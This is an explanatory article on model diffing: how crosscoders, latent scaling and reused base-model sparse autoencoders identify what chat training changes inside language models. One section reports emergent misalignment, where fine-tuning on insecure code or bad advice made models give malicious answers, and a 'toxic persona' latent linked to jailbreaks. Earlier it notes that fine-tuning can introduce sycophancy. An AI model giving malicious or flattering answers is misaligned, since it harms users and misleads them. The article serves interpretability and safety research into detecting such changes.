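# Finding what chat training adds to a language model: dictionary methods other than joint crosscoders

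## What it means for a chat model's feature to be new

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the same network on instructions and conversations until it answers questions, follows a turn-by-turn format and declines some requests. This chat training produces a chat model with the same architecture as the base model, and it uses far less computation than pretraining. Model diffing is the study of what such further training changes inside the network.

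Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, traced the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compared it with software review, where engineers read the changes since the last version instead of the whole program. Safety is another reason to study these changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning (any further training of a pretrained model) often introduces problems such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Earlier research mostly held that fine-tuning shifts and reuses what the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues think conclusive evidence for this is still missing. Getting that evidence requires a test that separates the features chat training created from the ones it took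 over, and the best-known test was badly wrong in its original form.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds its result to. The value of this list at one layer and one token is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used throughout this research, has 26 layers, and each of its activations is a vector of 2,304 numbers.

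Researchers assume that a model represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. A model can represent many more features than its activations have dimensions, provided the directions overlap only a little and few features are present at once. This is called superposition, and it means a reader can learn very little from the individual numbers in an activation vector.

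A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that takes an activation $h(x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each unit $j$ of the dictionary is a latent, with a firing strength $f_j(x)$ and a decoder direction $d_j$. A latent is the dictionary's estimate of a feature and can be a poor one. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

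$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|h(x) - \hat h(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part of the SAE's training loss is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second part penalises using many latents at once. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations very well from thousands of active latents, none of which would correspond to anything a person could name.

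The older choice for $S$ is an L1 penalty, the sum of the firing strengths. Take one latent with a direction of length 1, a feature present at strength 5, and $\lambda = 2$. The loss is $(5 - f)^2 + 2f$, which is 10 if the latent fires at the true strength of 5 but reaches its minimum of 9 at a strength of 4. For a feature present at strength 1, the loss is 2 if the latent fires at 1 and 1 if it does not fire, so it does not fire. The penalty therefore makes latents fire too weakly, or not at all when the feature is weak enough. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lists this suppression among the reasons for newer designs. L1 training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening a decoder direction and weakening the firing in proportion. Developers prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1 or by multiplying each firing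 strength by the length of its direction.

Bussmann and colleagues proposed BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a budget. For a batch of $n$ activations, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest firing strengths and sets all others to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch holds two tokens, one with candidate strengths 9, 7, 5 and 1, the other with 6, 2, 1 and 0. The budget is four, so BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5 at full strength, which gives the first token three latents and the second token one. In use, there is no batch to compare against, so a fixed threshold replaces the selection. This threshold is the smallest surviving strength (5 in this example), averaged over many training batches. In one dictionary they examined, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. At an equal average number of active latents, BatchTopK rebuilt activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more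 accurately than a rule that gives every token exactly $k$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used BatchTopK for every dictionary it trained.

### Measuring whether a difference matters

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary has caught the part of an activation that affects behaviour. For that, researchers look at the model's predictions and measure how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

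$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose that after a dubious request only two next tokens are possible, and the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2. An experimenter takes the base model's activation for the same text, inserts it into a middle layer of the chat model and runs the remaining layers. The probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of this hybrid from the chat model is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.22. The experimenter then adds to the base activation the contribution of some latents that are supposed to be specific to the chat model. The probabilities move to 0.65 and 0.35, and the divergence falls to about 0.06. The latents' KL recovery is the share of the original divergence they remove, here about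 73 percent.

### Five things that can happen to a feature

On a given text $x$, a feature adds $a(x)\,d$ to the activation, where $d$ is its direction and $a(x)$ its strength. Chat training can change which texts the feature appears on, how strong it is, and its direction. This gives five simple cases, shown here with hypothetical examples.

| Change | Strength $a(x)$ | Direction $d$ | Example |
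|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same | Same | "This text is in French" is present on the same texts as before, at the same strength. |
| Amplified | Larger, on the same texts | Same | "The tone is polite" is present in the same sentences, at twice the strength. |
| Repurposed | Present in other contexts | Same | "Someone declines a request" used to follow refusals by characters in novels. Now it appears as soon as a user asks for something harmful. |
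| Rotated | Same | Different | "This is a question" is present on the same questions, but along a direction that later layers read differently. |
| New | Absent from the base model | No counterpart in the base model | "The user is asking about the assistant itself" appears in a network that previously had no assistant to ask about. |

There is evidence for several of these. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in Gemma's chat model than in its base model and concluded that chat training amplifies representations that both models share. In a version of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand features whose directions in the base and fine-tuned models were weakly or even negatively correlated. They suspected that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later described this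 as "same features, used differently" and reproduced the pattern in a toy model by deliberately rotating directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports something close to repurposing in models trained to reason at length. It divides the difference between these models and their base models into mechanisms that an experimenter can already activate in the base model and a rule for when each mechanism should fire.

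The boundaries between the five categories are not sharp. A feature that has been amplified a thousandfold is new for most purposes. If a feature's direction has rotated by ninety degrees but it fires on exactly the same texts, it could equally well be one feature that moved or an old feature that vanished and was replaced by another. The right description depends on whether we identify a feature by its direction or by the texts on which it fires. Lindsey and colleagues faced this choice when they followed features from layer to layer, and they used the texts, whereas earlier work had used direction. Comparing two models requires the same choice, and there may be no neutral way to make it.

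### The crosscoder and its rule for "chat-only"

The method of Lindsey and colleagues is the crosscoder, against which researchers measure the alternatives. It is one dictionary for both models. The encoder reads the base activation and the chat activation of the same text together and produces a single firing strength per latent. The decoder has two directions per latent, one for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

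If a concept exists only in the chat model, the latent for it has nothing to contribute to the base reconstruction, and training should shrink its base direction to nothing. The length (norm) of the two directions then gives a label. Minder and colleagues write the rule as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

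A latent whose chat and base directions have equal lengths scores 0.5, and one with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 0.1 scores 0.975. Latents that score between 0.9 and 1 count as chat-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 as base-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with between four and five thousand latents in each model-specific group. The team presented the result as preliminary and said that most of the model-specific latents made no immediate sense to a reader. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found two oddities in similar models: model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts, and the two models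 had almost the same number of them.

Part of the clean separation comes from the loss. The L1 crosscoder penalises each latent by

$$f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

so it adds the two lengths separately. With lengths 3 and 4 the sum is 7, and removing the shorter direction saves 3. An ordinary SAE trained on both activations end to end would treat the two directions as one long vector of length 5, and removing the shorter part would save only 1. The crosscoder's form of the penalty thus pushes one of the two lengths toward zero much harder. Lindsey and colleagues chose it with model-specific features in mind, but a push toward zero can also produce zeros where the feature exists in both models. Decoder norms can mislead in other settings as well: *fmxcoders*, which examines crosscoders that span the layers of a single model, reports norms spread evenly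 across layers even though only one or two layers on average drive each latent.

### Two ways to mislabel a shared feature

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 crosscoder can label a latent chat-only when the base model also has the feature. In one, called complete shrinkage, the feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, the feature contributes 5 to the chat activation and 1 to the base activation, and the penalty weight is again 2. By the same arithmetic as in the L1 example above, the best chat direction has length 4, the best base direction has length 0, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is exactly 1. The rule therefore classifies the latent as chat-only, even though the base model has the feature at a fifth of its chat strength. The feature's contribution to the base activation is left in the base reconstruction error.

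Latent decoupling can occur even when both models represent a feature identically. Suppose a feature has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and is present at strength 3. One shared latent reconstructs it at a penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. Two latents, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction, give the same reconstruction when both fire at 3, for a penalty of $3 \times (0 + 1) + 3 \times (1 + 0) = 6$. The loss is the same, so training does not favour the shared latent over the pair. A shared feature can therefore appear in the results as one chat-only latent and one base-only latent.

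In a more realistic case, a feature is present in both models on some texts, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on still others. The most readable dictionary would have three latents, one for each situation. But the L1 loss is equally low with two latents, a "chat-only" one that is active whenever the feature is present in the chat model and a "base-only" one that is active whenever it is present in the base model.

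A BatchTopK crosscoder removes much of the incentive for both errors. It ranks latents by firing strength times summed decoder length and keeps the highest in the batch, with no penalty that shrinks the ones it keeps. In the decoupling example, the split pair takes up two of the limited places and the shared latent takes up only one.

### Latent scaling

To find out how many chat-only labels were false, Minder and colleagues needed a test that did not rely on decoder norms. Theirs is latent scaling. Take a latent's firing strengths and its chat direction, and ask by what single number $\beta$ one should multiply its contribution to match a model's actual activations as closely as possible. For $n$ tokens and a model $m$, either base or chat,

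$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

This is a least-squares problem in one unknown. The sum is a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{m}(x_i)\big)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the activations extend along the latent's direction when the latent fires. In a simplified case, the latent either fires at 1 or doesn't fire, and the feature is either present at strength $\alpha$ or absent. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the feature is present given that the latent fires, so $\beta$ combines the feature's strength with how often it is present when the latent fires.

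The base value alone is hard to interpret. Because of superposition, other features overlap with the latent's direction, and even a truly chat-specific latent can have a $\beta^{\text{base}}$ above zero. The test therefore divides by the chat value:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, so researchers interpret the latent as chat-specific. A ratio near 1 means it explains both models equally well. For example, suppose a latent with a direction of length 1 fires on three tokens at strengths 1, 2 and 2. The chat activations extend 1, 2 and 2 along the direction, so $\beta^{\text{chat}} = (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1$. The base activations extend 1, 1 and 0, so $\beta^{\text{base}} = (1 + 2 + 0)/9 \approx 0.33$, and the ratio $\nu$ is about 0.33.

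Two variants of the ratio separate the two errors. The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ replaces each activation with the part of it that the other latents don't reconstruct, and a high value is a sign of complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and a high value is a sign of decoupling, because other latents have reconstructed the same content in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific only if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5. These cut-offs are conventions, but the ratios correlate strongly with how much each latent improves the reconstruction of one model relative to the other.

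### How many chat-only latents were real

In their main experiment, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using a mix of web text and chats. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but 2,132 of them failed the scaling test: their ratio was above 0.6, which means that the base model contained much of what they described. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced only 134 chat-only latents, one of which failed the test. The team repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, including two in which an already fine-tuned model was given further, narrow training.

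| Models compared | L1: latents with Δ ≥ 0.9 | L1: false (ν > 0.6) | BatchTopK: latents with Δ ≥ 0.9 | BatchTopK: false (ν > 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
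| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros in the last column are weak evidence for BatchTopK, because the rule labeled no latents in those cases and so could not mislabel any. The Gemma and Llama rows provide the stronger evidence. On Gemma, BatchTopK yielded 301 latents with a scaling ratio below 0.2, against 13 for the L1 crosscoder, so its small totals do not mean that it merely finds less. Most of these 301 never reached the 0.9 cut-off, which suggests that the norm rule is strict under BatchTopK.

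The team also found direct evidence of decoupling. Among the L1 latents were 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions were nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs often fired together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60 percent of pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. These pairs look more like repurposing, where the two models use the same direction in different contexts, than like an artefact of the loss.

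A test on behaviour supported the diagnosis. Minder and colleagues ranked latents by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, added either the top or the bottom half to the base activations, and measured KL divergence over the opening tokens of the replies. With BatchTopK the top half cut the divergence by 50 percent and the bottom half by 6 percent. With L1 the top half did no better than the bottom half, so the norm rule carried no information about which latents mattered. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling brought the useful ones back to the top. The L1 crosscoder had found real chat-specific latents, in other words, and the norm rule had buried them among false ones. (Even the full set of latents, from either crosscoder, leaves a good part of the gap open.)

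The surviving BatchTopK latents are also easy to interpret. One fires on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris. Another fires far more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusals, with separate latents for requests for harmful instructions and for remarks that stereotype a group. About 40 percent fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

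A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK still favors shared features over specific ones, because a latent takes one place in the budget whether it serves one model or two. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, beats a chat-specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more chat-specific latents.

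They also concede that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires on different texts. This is a serious gap in identifying what is new, and a better sparsity rule does not close it. Latent scaling does not depend on the crosscoder, since it needs only firing strengths and a direction, which any dictionary supplies. Minder and colleagues asked whether the test might work on other dictionaries. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* and found it unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool.

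## Using a base model's dictionary on the chat model

The way to compare the two models that takes the least compute is to reuse an SAE trained on the base model, which developers often already have. The chat model's activations are vectors of the same length, so the same encoder can process them. If the base SAE reconstructs them well, researchers can describe both models with a single set of latents and look for the ones that fire differently. This works only if chat training leaves most of the residual stream unchanged, as it does in several models.

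### How well a base dictionary transfers

In July 2024, a team of four interpretability researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and its chat version. They trained an SAE with about 131,000 latents on a middle layer of each model, using 800 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and code. Then they ran each SAE on the other model. In every test they replaced the model's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured the language-modelling loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Their main score was the share of this loss that the reconstruction recovers:

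$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. For Mistral's chat model, the clean loss was 1.70 and the loss with zeros was 10.37. The base SAE's reconstruction gave a loss of 1.80, so it recovered $(10.37 - 1.80)/(10.37 - 1.70)$, or 98.85 percent, of the loss. The chat model's own SAE recovered 99.01 percent.

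The team ran the same test on two smaller pairs, Qwen1.5 0.5B from Alibaba and the first version of Gemma 2B (not the Gemma 2 2B discussed so far).

| Chat model | Dictionary | Active latents per token | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Its own | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model's | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Its own | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
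| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model's | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Its own | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model's | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

The last column shows the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It is negative when the reconstruction has a larger error than always guessing the average activation.

The Mistral result is a little weaker than the loss scores suggest. Those scores use a baseline that replaces the whole residual stream with zeros, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The team called this baseline very unrealistic. The base SAE added 0.10 to the loss, a quarter more than the 0.08 added by the chat SAE. It also used more latents and left 39 percent of the variance unexplained, against 31 percent for the chat SAE. On Qwen, the base SAE explained much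 less variance than the chat SAE but recovered more of the loss, so a good part of the variance apparently has little effect on the next token.

All these tests used text from the Pile without chat formatting, where one would expect the chat models to differ least from their base models. The team therefore also had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on the answers. Both did worse than on the Pile, but the base SAE still recovered 97.42 percent of the loss, close to the chat SAE's 97.67 percent.

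### Outlier tokens and the failure on Gemma

The scores in the table leave out tokens whose activations are many times longer than the rest, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. In Mistral's chat model, these made up about 0.2 percent of tokens, and nearly all were either the marker that opens every text or a line break. Including them raised the base SAE's average squared error from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowered the variance it explained from 60.9 to 32.2 percent. The loss recovered hardly changed (98.38 percent). Because so few tokens can dominate a reconstruction average, anyone who applies a base dictionary to a chat model has to decide how to handle them.

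On Gemma v1 2B, the transfer failed even without the outliers. The researchers traced the failure to the weights, which differ between that model's base and chat versions far more than is usual for fine-tuned models. Whether a dictionary transfers therefore depends on the particular pair of models, and researchers need to check this before they interpret anything.

The team solved the outlier problem by continuing to train the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, less than a hundredth of the number used to train a new SAE. With outliers included, the fine-tuned SAE recovered 98.75 percent of the loss and explained 65.4 percent of the variance, compared with 99.01 and 69.4 percent for the SAE trained from scratch. It also used fewer latents per token (86 against 101). The team did not check whether its latents were as easy to interpret.

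Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) later extended the transfer result to more models in *Feature Drift*. They trained base SAEs at three depths of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model. Moving from pretraining text to chats, still on the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Moving from the base model to the chat model on the same chats added another 2 to 3, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar text. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attributed to the large amount of conversation in those models' pretraining data. If that is right, a Qwen base model is not an equivalent starting point to the others, and chat training may have less to add to it.

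### What an average can hide

These results are good evidence that the residual streams of a base model and its chat version are similar on typical text, but weak evidence about new features, because a new feature may be rare. Suppose chat training creates a feature that is present on one token in 10,000, the base SAE misses it entirely, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, which is a very large error. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, and the loss recovered on Mistral falls by about 0.006 percentage points. The gap between the two Mistral dictionaries was 0.16 points, which is large enough to include the effect of more than twenty such features.

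Refusing harmful requests is a plausible example, since web text rarely calls for a refusal. The 2024 team asked what makes chat models refuse when their residual streams are so similar to those of base models. It left for later the question most relevant here, which is how many features stay the same, how many change, and how many appear or vanish.

### Ranking base latents by how much more they fire

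A frozen base dictionary can still be a diffing tool if researchers look at individual latents instead of averages. They run the same texts through both models, compute each latent's average firing strength in each, and subtract:

$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_x f_j\big(h^{\text{after}}(x)\big) - \operatorname{mean}_x f_j\big(h^{\text{before}}(x)\big)$$

Latents with a large positive $\Delta_j$ are candidates for what training strengthened. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this ranking to investigate emergent misalignment. Earlier research had found this effect in GPT-4o, which sometimes gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after fine-tuning on examples of insecure code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in any of eight fields, such as health, law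 and car maintenance.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and allowing 64 active latents per token. They used only pretraining text because they hypothesized that the representations behind this kind of generalization form during pretraining. They then applied the SAE to the finished chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misalignment, and averaged each latent's increase in activation over nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average increases as candidates.

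To test which candidates could cause misalignment, the team steered the original GPT-4o by adding a multiple of each latent's decoder direction to the activations at every token. It kept the 40 latents that produced the most misaligned answers, tuned the steering strength for each so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent, and ended with ten latents. Steering toward these latents made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

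The strongest of the ten had the tenth-largest increase of all 2.1 million latents. In pretraining text it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats it fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play an uninhibited character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Across the fine-tuning sets they examined, its increase separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones without error. The increase was visible even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or satire.

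The team also proposes a reason why fine-tuning would strengthen an existing feature. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent, with no other change, lowered its loss on every set of bad advice and raised it on almost every set of good advice. Training on bad advice therefore rewards a model for activating this feature. The feature also affects many other behaviours, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads. In the terms used earlier, this is an amplified or repurposed feature. The steering experiment supports this reading independently of the ranking, because a direction from the base dictionary is enough to produce the behaviour in a model without the harmful training.

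### How much the ranking does alone

The ranks of the ten final latents run from 10 to 573. Someone with only the list of increases would have had to go through hundreds of latents, most of them irrelevant, with no obvious reason to pick out these ten. The researchers narrowed the list mostly by steering, which requires an evaluation for a behaviour they already know about.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents without such an evaluation, using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning set instead of the 44 prompts. Out of 2.1 million latents, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor willing to read a hundred descriptions would therefore come across these four latents, but would still be guessing which of the hundred affect the model's behavior.

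Two later papers use variants of the method. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each field of advice, and sets up the comparison so that shifts due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. The researchers then choose latents by hand based on their descriptions, giving priority to those about jailbreaks, toxic content, deception and mockery. Prioritizing these topics makes sense when the target is misalignment, but it will tend to find what the researchers expected.

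*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applies one SAE to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. Zeroing the latents that changed most quickly ruined the model's performance on mathematics problems, whereas zeroing random latents did little damage. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly changes a small subset of latents tied to the task. Random latents are a weak comparison, though, because most latents are inactive on any given text, and zeroing those changes nothing. A better comparison would zero latents that did not change but fire on mathematics as often as the ones that did.

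All three studies fine-tune a chat model on narrow data, and none compares a base model with a chat model. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and its effect unusually prominent, so a standard SAE could be expected to keep working. They suggest that longer training might need other tools, such as crosscoders.

### The same idea on Gemma's chat training

Dumas and colleagues tried the larger comparison on Gemma 2 2B. They ran a base SAE on the chat model's activations and used latent scaling to find the latents that explained much more in the chat model than in the base model. These latents were not interpretable. This contrasts with the OpenAI result and with the interpretable latents that a BatchTopK crosscoder had found in the same pair of models.

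They offer five possible explanations and tested none of them:

- Template tokens may interfere with the firing patterns. A base model has seen few or no turn markers in pretraining, while the chat model does a lot of its work on them, as the crosscoder's many template latents suggest.
- The method may need the causal filter. OpenAI's filter discarded 990 of 1,000 candidates, and without it the OpenAI list might have looked rather unhelpful too.
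- The difference between a base model and a chat model may be too large.
- Their base SAE may have had too few latents or too little training.
- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, and OpenAI used pretraining text alone.

The causal filter seems the hardest of these to fix. Wang and colleagues could steer toward one behaviour and grade the answers for it. Chat training instils many behaviours at once, so a researcher would have to choose which to test and repeat the exercise for each, which defeats the purpose of an open-ended search. The size of the difference is also a plausible cause. The transfer results do not rule it out, because a base SAE can reconstruct chat activations well on average and still poorly describe the part that changed.

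The selection rule may add to the problem. A base latent can have a low scaling ratio because the chat model uses an old feature in a new context, in which case its old meaning should help. But the ratio can also be low because the latent overlaps with something the base model lacks and fires in its place. Such a latent would look like noise to a reader. Dumas and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the published results are not enough to determine how common it is.

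### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much a frozen dictionary's latents change when the activations barely do. He started with Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and public SAEs for that version, so "base" here means the model before further fine-tuning, not a purely pretrained one. He fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, arithmetic word problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, using 50 examples for tool calls and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. At regular intervals, he compared each copy with the original on held-out examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

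| Training task (after 2,000 examples) | Layer | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latent firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

These figures are for the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 latents. The paper's introduction has 0.509 where its table has 0.557. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning.

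Both columns can be right because activations usually have a large component that the latents leave out. This component is nearly the same on every token, and the SAE handles it with its bias vector. Suppose it has length 10. On some token the original model adds features A and B, each at strength 2, and the fine-tuned model adds A and C, also at strength 2, with all directions at right angles. The two activations have a cosine similarity of $(100 + 4)/(100 + 4 + 4)$, or 0.96, even though one of the two active features has changed. The latents' firing strengths are (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), with a cosine similarity of $4/8$, or 0.5.

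The example also helps explain the 2024 result. The base dictionary has latents for A, B and C, so it rebuilds both activations perfectly. Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary has suitable directions, but the latents that fire can still differ between the two activations.

Some of the drop in latent similarity probably comes from small changes in the activations that barely affect meaning. The SAEs in this experiment set any firing strength below a learned threshold to zero. If a latent's threshold is 1, a change from 1.05 to 0.95 switches it off completely. In a very large dictionary, several latents often have similar directions, so a slight change in the activation's direction can make one fire instead of another with hardly any change in meaning. Applying random changes of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop comes from these effects. Until someone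 does that, it is hard to tell how much change in meaning 0.557 represents.

Chopra also claims that refusals alter early layers more than late ones, based on a count of 30 altered latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the procedure collects ten latents for each direction of change that it flags as unusual, so these counts reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. There is better evidence that the effect grows with depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports something similar for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions worked almost equally well inside the tuned model at five layers, and differed only at the deepest layer tested.

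Galichin and colleagues observed good reconstruction and shifting latents in the same experiment. For tokens on which the base and chat activations had a similarity below 0.9 (13 to 17 percent of all tokens, depending on depth), they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their SAEs use 100 latents per token, so about 18 to 67 were the same in both models. From this they argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts, which they call feature drift, and does not learn new ones.

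A second measurement from the same paper makes this conclusion less secure. On the selected tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, and got values between 0.3 and 0.7. They point out that a value below 1 means the dictionary captures chat-specific patterns that the base activation lacks. But the error is still large relative to the difference between the activations, and it could include features that the base dictionary does not contain.

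### No slot for a new feature

A frozen base dictionary contains only directions learned from the base model. If chat training creates a feature with a new direction, the dictionary has no latent for it, so the feature's contribution shows up in other latents, in the reconstruction error, or in both.

Suppose the new feature is present at strength 5, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with latent A and 0.5 with latent B, which are orthogonal. Superposition makes some overlap like this hard to avoid. If the encoder projects the activation onto each latent's direction, A fires at 3 and B at 2.5. Together they account for $9 + 6.25 = 15.25$ of the feature's squared length of 25. The remaining 9.75, or 39 percent, is left in the reconstruction error, which no latent describes.

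A ranking by increase would then list A and B as features that chat training strengthened. A researcher who looked up the pretraining texts on which A and B fire would find two old concepts and might conclude that the chat model combines them. That could be a fair description of some new features, but for others the overlap in direction would be a coincidence. A rotated feature causes a milder version of the same error. If its direction turns until its cosine with the old one is 0.7, the old latent fires at 70 percent of its former strength and the feature seems to have weakened.

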